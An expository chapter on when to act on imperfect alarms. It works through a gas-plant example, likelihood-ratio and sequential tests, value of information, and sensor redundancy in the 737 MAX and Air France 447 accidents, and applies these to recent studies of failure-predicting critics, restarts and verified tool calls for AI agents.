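When nobody knows the base rate, for example because a monitor is looking for a new kind of attack, the designer usually chooses the highest false-alarm rate they will accept and then looks for the alarm rule with the highest hit rate within that limit. This method goes back to Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933).

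Among rules that keep the false-alarm rate within a cap, the one with the highest hit rate sounds the alarm whenever the likelihood ratio of the reading exceeds a cutoff. The designer sets the cutoff so that the false-alarm rate just reaches the cap. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states that the likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful of all tests with the same significance level, where power corresponds to the hit rate and significance level to the false-alarm rate.

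The proof considers what happens when the designer counts one more reading as an alarm. The hit rate rises by the probability of that reading with a leak, and the false-alarm rate rises by its probability without a leak. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, so the designer should choose the readings with the highest ratios first and stop when the false-alarm rate reaches its limit.

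The rule does not tie the cap to the costs. The plant's alarm meets a 5% cap however rare leaks are. But if only one shift in 1,000 had a leak, shutting down after every alarm would cost about 5,140 over 10,000 shifts, while ignoring the alarm would cost 1,000. A designer who picks a cap also implicitly assumes a base rate. In the plant, a 5% cap puts the cutoff at a likelihood ratio of 1, which would minimise costs only if 10% of shifts had leaks.

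In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to a monitor that stops coding agents when they seem likely to fail. They cap the share of would-be successful attempts that the monitor stops. For one agent, the monitor caught 30.5% of failing attempts with a 5% cap and 68.3% with a 25% cap. Which cap is better depends on what happens after the monitor stops the agent.

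### When the intervention only partly works

The plant's shutdown prevents all the damage from a leak. Suppose it prevented only half, because gas already in the pipes kept escaping. Shutting down during a leak would then cost 10 + 50 = 60, which is only 40 less than keeping the plant running, and the threshold would rise to 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%. The alarm would be as accurate as before, but the agent should now ignore it. A 16% chance of a leak justifies a shutdown only if the shutdown prevents at least 62% of the damage.

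Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate the threshold by dividing the harm of the treatment by the product of its effectiveness and the severity of the disease. For the half-effective shutdown this is 10 / (0.5 × 100), again 20%. They also weight the harm by how much the patient minds it, so a patient who dreads the side effects has a higher threshold.

Interventions on AI agents are usually less dependable than a shutdown valve. A monitor is often meant to detect whether the agent's current attempt at a task would fail if left alone. The intervention may be to warn the agent, undo a step or start again. Any of these can fail to save a failing attempt, and can also ruin one that would have succeeded.

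### A good predictor that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the attempt will fail. The area under its ROC curve was 0.94 on new tasks. They let the critic interrupt agents built on three language models, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, up to three times per task, whenever it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%. One version of the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again, and the other left the action in place and added a warning.

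On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the critic helped none of the agents. MiniMax's success rate fell from 64% to 38% when the system undid its actions. Qwen's fell by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the version. GLM's was unchanged at best and fell by up to 4 points.

Whether a critic helps depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that become failures. The critic rescues p × r of all tasks and ruins (1 − p) × d, so

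change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r > d − p × d. Moving the last term to the left gives p × (r + d) > d, and so

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side has the same form as the action threshold, with disruption replacing the harm from a false alarm and recovery replacing the harm from a miss. But it is the threshold for switching the critic on at all, because r and d already reflect how often the critic raises an alarm.

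In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen failed 42 without the critic. With the critic, 7 of those failures became successes (a 17% recovery rate), but 11 of the 58 successes became failures (a 19% disruption rate). These rates put the break-even failure rate at 53%, so the critic helps only if Qwen fails more often than that without it. Qwen's failure rate was 42%, and it gave four fewer correct answers with the critic.

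ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, was much harder for the agents. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time, with a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. The failure rate was above the break-even rate of 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%, so the critic should help. It ruined more than half of the successes, but there were so few that rescuing about one failure in eight outweighed the losses. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the version with the largest gain raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

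This margin is small. If the true recovery rate were 7% instead of 12%, the break-even rate would be 89%, the same as Qwen's failure rate. The disruption rate is also uncertain, because an 11% success rate on 50 tasks is only five or six successes.

The condition also holds automatically for any pilot in which the critic rescues more tasks than it ruins. It can predict results on later tasks only if r and d stay the same, and Vasudev and colleagues expect them to change from one kind of task to another. Their figures for GLM are also hard to reconcile. They list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, yet GLM's average success rate did not rise on either benchmark.

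All the traced disruptions began with an interruption in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer at once, but started searching when the critic interrupted it. The search led to further interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With the critic switched on, MiniMax left 46% of HotPotQA questions unanswered, up from 3% without it.

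Even a critic that interrupted only the attempts that were going to fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by just 4 to 8 points. Running every task twice and keeping the better answer would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, although that also assumes a perfect judge of the answers.

### What calibration could not fix

The critic was overconfident, so Vasudev and colleagues rescaled its probabilities to match actual failure rates more closely. This reduced the average mismatch by 58% for GLM, 44% for Qwen and 3% for MiniMax. GLM's interruptions also fell from 2.5 to 0.7 per task, while MiniMax's hardly changed. On HotPotQA, no calibrated version beat the agent working alone. On ALFWorld, where interruptions tended to help, the uncalibrated critic usually did better because it interrupted more.

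*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains why rescaling does so little. Rescaling changes the scores but keeps the attempts in the same order of risk, so a threshold on the original scores could pick out any group of attempts that a threshold on the rescaled scores does. An agent needs calibrated probabilities if it compares them with a fixed figure such as 10%, but no rescaling can separate two attempts with the same score.

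Two such attempts may need different responses. Suppose some of the plant's leaks were on the wrong side of the shut-off valve. Two alarms could then each mean a 16% chance of a leak, but a shutdown would help with only one. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in ALFWorld by replaying attempts up to the same point and then trying each available action. Among attempts with a failure score above 0.7, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. Rescaling a different score, based on confidence, cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

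### False alarms that a robot can afford

A simulator can show what happens both with and without an intervention. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied two AI models that control a robot arm based on camera images and instructions. The study ran 1,562 simulated attempts at object-handling tasks, 262 of which failed, and saved the full state of the robot and its surroundings every 8 or 10 steps.

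They then restored saved points and ran several branches forward from each one. In some branches the robot continued. In others it first made a fixed recovery movement. It paused, sometimes lowered the arm and let go of what it was holding, and then pulled back. They ran 128,340 branches in total. To check the method, they replayed 3,000 saved points without changes, and every replay reproduced the original movements exactly.

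Whether a failing attempt can still be saved depends on what the robot can do about it. One of the models failed 66 attempts on a set of altered tasks. Only 14 of these failures had a saved point from which continuing would have had at least an even chance of success. The recovery movement raised that number to 33. But for a deliberately weakened version of the model, the same movement lowered the number from 50 to 43 out of 51 failures.

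The researchers also calculated when it pays to stop an attempt and reset the robot. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the time that it would have gone on wasting. Stopping a good attempt costs an unnecessary reset and a whole new attempt. Let p be the failure rate, h the alarm's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. Acting on the alarm breaks even when

p × h × saving per failure caught = (1 − p) × f × loss per false alarm

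Solving for f gives the highest false-alarm rate that the system can afford:

break-even false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × h × saving per failure caught / loss per false alarm

For the plant, this limit is 1/99 × 0.95 × 90/10 = 8.6%, so the alarm's 5% false-alarm rate is low enough. The robots had a much smaller margin for false alarms. The study measures losses in resets and assumes that the time taken by a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a reset.

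With the first model, 13.7% of attempts failed. A simple monitor, which sounds an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while, caught 88% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping then saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. With 0.159 failures per success, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, and acting on its alarms took about 28% more effort per completed task than never intervening.

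Even a detector that recognised every failing attempt at its first step would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate were at most 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the model and which good attempts it interrupted.

The usual ways of scoring monitors did not reveal the problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues rated monitors on five measures of detection and timing, including three versions of the area under the ROC curve. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, 61 of the 75 ratings were favourable, but none of the combinations was clearly better on cost than never intervening. The tests overlap, so these counts are not independent evidence, but the ratings still clearly disagree with the cost results.

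Part of the explanation is that every failed attempt in the study ran out of time. Failed attempts were therefore longer than successful ones, so a score that only counted steps had a perfect area of 1. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each attempt, the area for the simple movement monitor fell from 0.98 to 0.64.

One monitor was set for a 5% false alarm rate on one group of attempts, but it averaged 26.5% on others.

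Acting on alarms did better where failures were common. With the weakened versions of the model, using one monitor improved results in three of six tests, and the largest improvement came where 34% of attempts failed. Using the recovery movement instead of a reset cut the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to establish a gain in the main tests.

The break-even rates are also low because a failure in these simulations only wastes time. Missing a failure would do more harm if a robot could break something or a plant could leak, so more false alarms would be acceptable.

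### What a 90% accurate monitor is worth

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, examine restarts, in which an agent abandons its attempt and begins again with whatever budget is left. Let q be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if it continued, and s the chance that a fresh one would. The alarm stops a share (1 − q) × h of attempts that would have failed, and each of these now succeeds with probability s. It also stops a share q × f that would have succeeded, and each of these now fails with probability 1 − s. So

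gain in success rate = (1 − q) × h × s − q × f × (1 − s)

Suppose half of all attempts would succeed if left alone, and the monitor has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The monitor is then right 90% of the time, regardless of how often restarts succeed. Restarting when it raises an alarm changes the overall success rate by 0.5 × s − 0.05, where s is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds. If fresh attempts never succeed, the success rate falls by 5 percentage points. If 10% of them succeed, it stays the same, and if 80% do, it rises by 35 points, though restarting every attempt without a monitor would already raise it by 30.

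These are calculations, and measuring q and s for a real agent takes many attempts. Jain and Vedam audited 130 attempts by coding agents to fix 19 bugs in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, with five attempts for each pairing of a bug and a language model. At six points in an attempt, they compared the estimated chance of success from continuing with the estimated chance from restarting. They gave each estimate a confidence interval, made wide enough that all the intervals had a 95% chance of being correct together, and certified a choice only if its two intervals did not overlap.

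At least one attempt was still running in 103 of these comparisons, and the method could not certify a choice in any of them. Five attempts are too few for such a strict test, so this result does not show that restarting and continuing are equally good. Showing in this way that a chance of success is below 10% would take 90 attempts without a single success.

The audit also exposed a misleading gain that came entirely from one attempt at one bug. On the first seven bugs, restarting every attempt that had not finished after 16 calls to the model seemed to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 percentage points. The attempt responsible was the only one of five at that bug still running after 16 calls. It later failed, while four in five fresh attempts succeeded within the remaining budget. Averaged over the seven bugs, the gain is 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.0229.

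The gain did not reappear on new bugs. In one group, the model's every attempt succeeded before the 16th call, so there was nothing to restart. In a harder group, one of 25 attempts succeeded, at call 23, and the restart rule would have ended that attempt before it succeeded. Even a perfect alarm would have gained nothing in these data, because fresh attempts at the harder bugs also failed within the remaining budget. For the second model, which often needed more than 16 calls, the same rule cut the success rate by 42 points.

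This part of the study tested a timer, not a trained monitor. It also tested only restarts from scratch, which discard all the agent's work.

### Better recovery from the same alarms

Wang and colleagues keep some of that work. When their monitor stops a coding agent, a fresh attempt starts with an empty conversation, but it can inspect the stopped attempt's code changes and decide whether to use them. They compared this with ordinary restarts on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Without a monitor, their Qwen3.6-27B agent solved 66.6% of the bugs. With the false-alarm cap at 25%, the same alarms had very different results:

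| | Ordinary restart | Restart with earlier edits |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped attempts that would have failed but now succeed | 20.2% | 28.9% |
| Stopped attempts that would have succeeded but now fail | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Bugs solved | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra computing, in tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The condition derived for the critic explains the difference. The monitor stopped 68% of failing attempts and about 24% of successful ones. With ordinary restarts, r was 0.68 × 0.202, or about 14%, and d was 0.24 × 0.275, or about 7%. The break-even failure rate was therefore about 32%, just below the agent's actual 33.4%, so restarting brought almost no gain. With the earlier edits, the monitor was just as accurate, but r rose to about 20% and d fell to about 2%, which lowered the break-even rate to about 10%.

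In the same study, a stronger model advised agents during their attempts. The advice raised a weaker agent's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered the Qwen3.6-27B agent's by 3.2. As with the critic, the effect depended on how the agent responded to the interruption.

Zhang and colleagues improved decisions about when to intervene by training the monitor to predict how much a handover would achieve, instead of whether the agent would fail. They kept its inputs and learning method the same. In their replays with an expert, the change cut the average shortfall from the best available action from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth about 1.

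They then tried a controller trained on intervention outcomes on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with the stronger model GPT-5.4 available to take over. A system that handed over whenever failure looked likely did so in 48% of tasks and succeeded in 37%. The new controller handed over in 35% and succeeded in 45%. Its advantage was small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only intervention was having the same model check its own answer. Each study got its strongest results on one benchmark, where the intervention could rescue a good share of failing attempts.

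### What to measure in a pilot

A designer can find out whether an intervention helps by running the same tasks with and without it. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. It should estimate:

- the failure rate without the intervention, on tasks like those the agent will face;
- the hit rate and false-alarm rate, on tasks that played no part in setting the alarm;
- the share of correctly flagged failures that the intervention rescues;
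- the share of wrongly flagged successes that it ruins;
- the cost of intervening, including delay, and the value of a success.

The first two give the probability P that an attempt will fail once the alarm has sounded. Let a be the share of flagged failures rescued, b the share of flagged successes ruined, c the cost of intervening and V the value of a success. Intervening adds P × a × V, loses (1 − P) × b × V and costs c, so it is worthwhile when

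P > (b + c/V) / (a + b)

The plant is the special case in which a shutdown always works and does no damage beyond its cost, so a = 1 and b = 0. With c = 10 and V = 100, the threshold is 10%, as before. Both a and b may depend on when the alarm sounds, so a designer may need separate figures for early and late alarms.

Small pilots can detect only large effects. In the Qwen run with 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries, if each of the 18 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would have happened 48% of the time. A hundred tasks would be enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but not to reliably distinguish a small loss from a small gain. Some outcomes also change between runs by chance, and running the tasks twice without the intervention shows how many.

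Rare problems need a different test design because a hundred ordinary shifts at the plant would include only about one leak, too few to estimate a hit rate or to learn how well a shutdown works. The operators could measure the false-alarm rate during normal running, but they would have to stage leaks to measure the other two.

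## Checking a signal and combining several

If the plant agent has only the alarm, shutting down at a 16% chance of a leak is its best option. An inspection, a second sensor or a repeated reading can lead to a better decision, but only if the extra evidence arrives in time and does not fail for the same reasons as the alarm.

### What an inspection is worth

The earlier comparison of the agent's three options put the value of a perfect inspection after an alarm at about 8.4. That value depends on how probable a leak already is. Let P be this probability. Below the 10% action threshold, an agent with no inspection would keep the plant running, at an expected cost of 100 × P. Above it, the agent would shut down, at a cost of 10. With a free and perfect inspection the agent would shut down only for real leaks, at an expected cost of 10 × P. So

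value of a perfect inspection = 90 × P below the threshold, and 10 − 10 × P above it

The value of an inspection peaks at 9 when P is exactly 10%, where the agent has no reason to prefer either act. At the start of a shift, when P is 1%, an inspection is worth 0.9, slightly less than its price of 1. After a silent alarm it is worth about 0.05. Routine inspections would therefore waste money, but an alarm makes an inspection worth buying. At this price, the agent should inspect when P is between 1.1% and 90%, and shut down at once when P is above 90%. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 extension of the treatment threshold gives physicians two similar limits, for when to start testing and when to treat without a test.

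Real inspections make mistakes. Suppose this one finds 90% of leaks and wrongly reports a leak in 2% of the cases without one. After an alarm, there is a 16.2% chance that it reports a leak, rightly or wrongly, and a 1.6% chance that it misses a real one. The agent shuts down if the inspection reports a leak and otherwise keeps running, so

expected cost = 1 for the inspection + 0.162 × 10 for shutdowns + 0.016 × 100 for missed leaks = 4.2

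That is worse than the 2.6 of a perfect inspection, but still much better than shutting down without looking.

An inspection used alone is worthless if none of its possible results would change what the agent does. One that found only 40% of leaks, with the same 2% rate of false reports, would leave a 10.5% chance of a leak after an all-clear, so the agent would shut down whatever the result. Yet two independent inspections of this quality would be useful together. If both gave an all-clear, the probability of a leak would fall to 6.7% and the agent could keep the plant running. Not counting the price of the inspections, this would cut its expected cost from 10 to about 7.2. An agent that evaluated each inspection separately would miss this saving because it would run neither.

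Valuing several checks together is harder than valuing one, because ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 possible combinations of results. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) gives a shortcut that uses the logarithm of each signal's likelihood ratio, called its *weight of evidence*. These weights can be added if the signals are independent given the true state. With many signals, the sum roughly follows a bell curve, so the agent can estimate how likely the evidence is to cross its threshold without listing every combination.

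### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. He was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A racehorse may have one probability of winning given that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and everything else known about the race. The puzzle is why a gambler should prefer the second probability if both are correct for the evidence they use.

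Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let H stand for a possible state, E for a possible result of looking, and u(A, H) for the value of act A in state H. The two expected values are

deciding now: max over A of Σ over E of [ Σ over H of P(H) × P(E | H) × u(A, H) ]

looking first: Σ over E of max over A of [ Σ over H of P(H) × P(E | H) × u(A, H) ]

The brackets are identical, and only the order of the first two operations differs. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result, whereas one that decides now has to use the same act for all of them. Looking first cannot do worse on average, because the agent could still choose the same act every time, and it does strictly better unless a single act is best after every result.

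The plant's alarm is evidence of this kind. Based on the earlier totals for 10,000 shifts, it saves 3,600 if the agent can only respond by shutting down, and 7,960 if an inspection can come first.

Others had reached similar results before Good. Torsell describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, an argument about repeated bets that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, and a proof in L. J. Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

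### When free evidence can do harm

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms makes the theorem's assumptions explicit, including that looking changes neither the state nor the available acts. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when asked, says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. A leak test that opened a valve and released gas would also change the state it was meant to check.

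Another assumption is that the agent expects to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. An agent that commits the base-rate fallacy does not update this way. In the earlier case of one leak in 1,000 shifts, it would shut down after every alarm and do better with no alarm.

The theorem also assumes that the agent does not treat its own choice as evidence about the state. It fails in *evidential decision theory*, where an act is judged partly by what choosing it would indicate. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable test predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. But if the player could look inside it first, taking both boxes would be better by $1,000 whatever the player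 saw. The player would then take both, which is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so a player who follows this theory would refuse the free look.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list further exceptions. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can reduce welfare because of how other people respond to it. For example, an intruder who learned which alarms lead to inspections might change tactics. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found other exceptions when an agent's probabilities are imprecise, which could matter for an agent that has only a rough idea of its alarm's error rates.

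Skyrms, however, extends the theorem to experiences that change an agent's probabilities without being conclusive, provided that its current probability equals the average of the probabilities it might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. The plant's alarm meets this condition. The agent's probability rises to 16.1% in the 5.9% of shifts when the alarm sounds and falls to 0.05% in the rest, which averages to the original 1%.

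### Checks that take too long

Good's theorem covers evidence that is free to gather, but the main drawback of gathering evidence is often the delay. If a leak does damage D before a perfect inspection is finished, the expected cost is 2.6 + 0.161 × D for inspecting after an alarm and 10 for shutting down at once, so inspecting is better only if D is below about 46. If a leak did its total damage of 100 evenly over eight hours, the inspection would have to finish within about 3 hours and 40 minutes. For the inspection that finds 90% of leaks, the limit is D = 40, because that inspection saves less even without a delay.

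A cheap, reversible step may remove the conflict. If the agent could pause the plant during the inspection, losing 2 in output, and the pause prevented any leak from causing damage, the expected cost would be about 4.6 no matter how quickly a leak would otherwise cause damage.

### Checking until the evidence is strong enough

Sometimes an agent can decide after each reading whether to take another. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, presents a rule for this, in which the investigator first decides what risk of each kind of error to accept. The procedure, called the *sequential probability ratio test*, works as follows:

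1. Choose a tolerated false-alarm rate, α, and a tolerated miss rate, β.
2. Set an upper bound of (1 − β) / α and a lower bound of β / (1 − α).
3. Start with a running total of 1, and multiply it by the likelihood ratio of each new reading.
4. Conclude that there is a problem if the total reaches the upper bound, and that there is none if it reaches the lower bound. Between the bounds, take another reading.

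Suppose a gas sensor gives a positive reading 80% of the time when there is a leak and 20% of the time when there is not. A positive reading multiplies the total by 4, and a negative one divides it by 4. If the agent accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a leak, the bounds are 19 and 1/19. If the readings are positive, negative, positive, positive and positive, the total goes from 4 to 1, 4, 16 and then 64. The agent stops at the fifth reading, because 64 is above 19, and concludes that there is a leak. With these numbers, it always stops once one kind of reading outnumbers the other by three.

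This test needs 4.8 readings on average and is wrong 1.5% of the time, whether or not there is a leak. The error rate is below the tolerated 5% because the total overshoots the bound. An agent that always took nine readings and went with the majority would be wrong 2% of the time. The test uses fewer readings on average because it can stop after the first three if they agree. About one test in twenty needs more than nine readings, so an agent with a deadline also needs a rule for stopping early. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

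Like the false-alarm cap discussed earlier, Wald's bounds don't depend on the base rate. If the agent ran this test at the start of an ordinary shift, a total of 64 would raise the probability of a leak from 1% to only 39%. After an alarm, the same total would raise the probability from 16% to 92%.

The multiplication is valid only if each reading is new evidence. If the sensor's needle is stuck, ten readings give no more information than one, but the running total would still cross a bound within three readings.

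### Two alarms that agree or disagree

The same caution applies to separate devices. Suppose the plant has two leak alarms, each with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and both sound. If their errors are independent, so that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, the agent can multiply the odds of a leak by 19 twice. This raises the odds from 1:99 to 361:99, or a probability of 78%.

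If the second alarm repeats the output of the first, the probability stays at 16%. The agent sees the same pair of alarms in both cases, so it can't interpret them without knowing how they are wired. Language-model agents can face this problem when several web pages repeat one original report.

If one of two independent alarms sounds and the other stays silent, the silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. This exactly cancels the evidence from the first alarm, and the probability returns to 1%. Silence from a less sensitive alarm is weaker evidence. If the second alarm missed half of all leaks, its silence would leave the probability at about 9%.

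Most real pairs of alarms are somewhere between fully independent and exact copies. Suppose a burst of steam sets off both alarms in 1% of leak-free shifts, and their other false alarms are independent. Each alarm still has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so testing either one alone would not reveal the shared cause. But both sound falsely in about 1.2% of leak-free shifts instead of 0.25%, which lowers the probability of a leak when both sound from 78% to 44%. Adding more alarms of the same type cannot solve this, because steam would set them all off together in 1% of shifts, about as often as there is a leak. Even if a hundred alarms sounded at once, the probability of a leak could not be much above 50%.

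### Voting among sensors

Designers often build in a fixed rule for combining sensors. With independent alarms of the plant's quality, the common rules would give:

| Respond when | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only alarm sounds | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| either of two sounds | 99.75% | 9.75% | 9% |
| both of two sound | 90.25% | 0.25% | 78% |
| at least two of three sound | 99.3% | 0.7% | 58% |

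Anthropic's two-stage checker for coding agents follows the third rule and blocks an action only when both stages flag it, so adding the second stage cut false alarms but raised misses. A majority vote of three sensors reduces both kinds of error compared with a single sensor, because two sensors have to fail in the same way at the same time to produce a wrong result. Numerical readings can be combined similarly by taking the middle value of three, since one extreme reading has little effect on it.

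A *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several supposedly separate parts, undoes much of this benefit. With the bursts of steam, the two-out-of-three rule would have a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, twice the figure in the table, and steam would cause about two-thirds of those false alarms.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two aircraft accidents show the difference between having too few sensors and having several that fail together. In the first, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

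The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. According to a review by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), erroneous data from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS. An earlier repair had left that sensor miscalibrated, and nobody had noticed. The aircraft's computers labelled its false readings "valid", which meant only that the sensor's electrical circuit was sound.

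One false signal could also trigger MCAS repeatedly. Whenever a pilot countered MCAS with the electric trim switch and released it, the function reset, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a crew facing the same fault had cut off power to the trim motor and landed safely. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after the same kind of sensor failure. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes one of them, that MCAS relied on a single sensor, "making it vulnerable to erroneous input from that sensor".

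The aircraft already had two such sensors. A cockpit message was supposed to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and stops MCAS from acting when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. With only two sensors, the software cannot determine which one is wrong, so stopping MCAS makes sense only because flying without it is much less dangerous than letting it act on a false reading. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too high, and capped how far it can move the tail so that pilots keep control if it acts wrongly.

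### Air France Flight 447

The Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board, had the kind of redundancy that MCAS lacked. According to the French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), three sets of probes fed three separate computers, each of which calculated the airspeed. The flight controls normally used the middle value. If one speed differed too much from the other two, the controls rejected it and averaged the remaining two. If those two also differed too much, the controls rejected both and switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

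All the probes measured air pressure through a forward-facing tube, and all were flying through the same cloud. Ice crystals can enter such a tube faster than its heater can melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the calculated speed. In BEA's example, the indicated speed would fall from 272 knots to 97. The probes on this aircraft met requirements stricter than the certification standards, but high concentrations of ice crystals could still exceed what they were designed for.

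Voting could not recover the correct speed. If ice had blocked two probes to the same extent, the outlier rule would have rejected the probe that still worked. Airbus had a separate safeguard for simultaneous failures, which changed the control mode if the voted speed fell by more than 30 knots in a second.

The system detected the disagreement, and the autopilot disconnected. The false speeds lasted about a minute at most. But the pilots got no clear message that the measured speeds were inconsistent, and neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which relies on pitch and engine thrust. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speeds first went wrong. BEA attributes the accident to this whole chain of events, including the ice and gaps in training and cockpit design.

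The stall warning also depended on the speed measurements. When the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped, so the end of the warning was not evidence that the stall was over. The crew may also have thought that the brief stall warnings early in the emergency were false. BEA lists this among the possible reasons they did not act on the later, continuous warning.

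A second angle-of-attack reading would have exposed the fault in the 737 MAX, but on Flight 447, a fourth probe of the same type would probably have iced up too. A cross-check based on a different physical principle would have been better, and the pitch-and-thrust procedure gave the crew a way to fly safely without any speed reading.

### Error messages that may be false

A software agent receives a false signal when a tool carries out an action but reports an error. For example, a payment request may reach the bank, but the bank's reply may get lost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists retrying as one way a robust agent copes with tool errors. But if the first payment went through, retrying will make a second one.

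*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested whether agents should check before they retry. An agent built on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite performed two simulated office tasks. It activated a customer's account and sent a single welcome message in the first, and recorded an invoice in the second. The researchers injected four kinds of fault: a timeout after the tool had received the request, a delay before a change became visible, a partly completed action, and a conflict with someone else's change. At the highest fault level, the probability of a timeout was 35%.

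One version of the agent retried after any error. The other used a software wrapper that first read the system's records to see whether the action had taken effect. It retried, at most once, only if the records showed that the action had not. Each version did each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs in total. The share of runs with a duplicated action was:

| Fault level | Customer task, retry at once | Customer task, check first | Invoice task, retry at once | Invoice task, check first |
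|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

Four of the six reductions were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other two, for the customer task at low and medium fault levels, just missed it. At the highest fault level, checking first also raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100%. The formal success test for that task covered the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages sent, which would explain how every run could succeed when a fifth of them duplicated an action.

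The comparison does not isolate the effect of checking, because the wrapper also attached an *idempotency key* to each request. This key lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The researchers had told the other version to leave such keys out. A key makes a mistaken retry harmless even though it doesn't show whether the action happened, so the agent has less need to check.

In a separate run of the customer task at the medium fault level, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared three versions. Retrying immediately succeeded about 58% of the time and duplicated actions in 42% of runs. Checking first and retrying only if necessary raised success to 72% and cut duplicates to 28%. Checking without ever retrying had 80% success and 20% duplicates. The test was too small to rank the last two, but most of the benefit evidently came from the check.

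The check can be wrong too. If a change takes time to appear in the records, an agent that looks too soon will conclude that the action failed and repeat it. The wrapper therefore allows a third answer, "unknown", and waits before checking again. Waiting causes a delay, as in the plant, but here it also makes the check more reliable. All these results come from one small model and two simulated tasks, and the researchers wrote the checks for each task by hand.

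### Monitors that miss the same things

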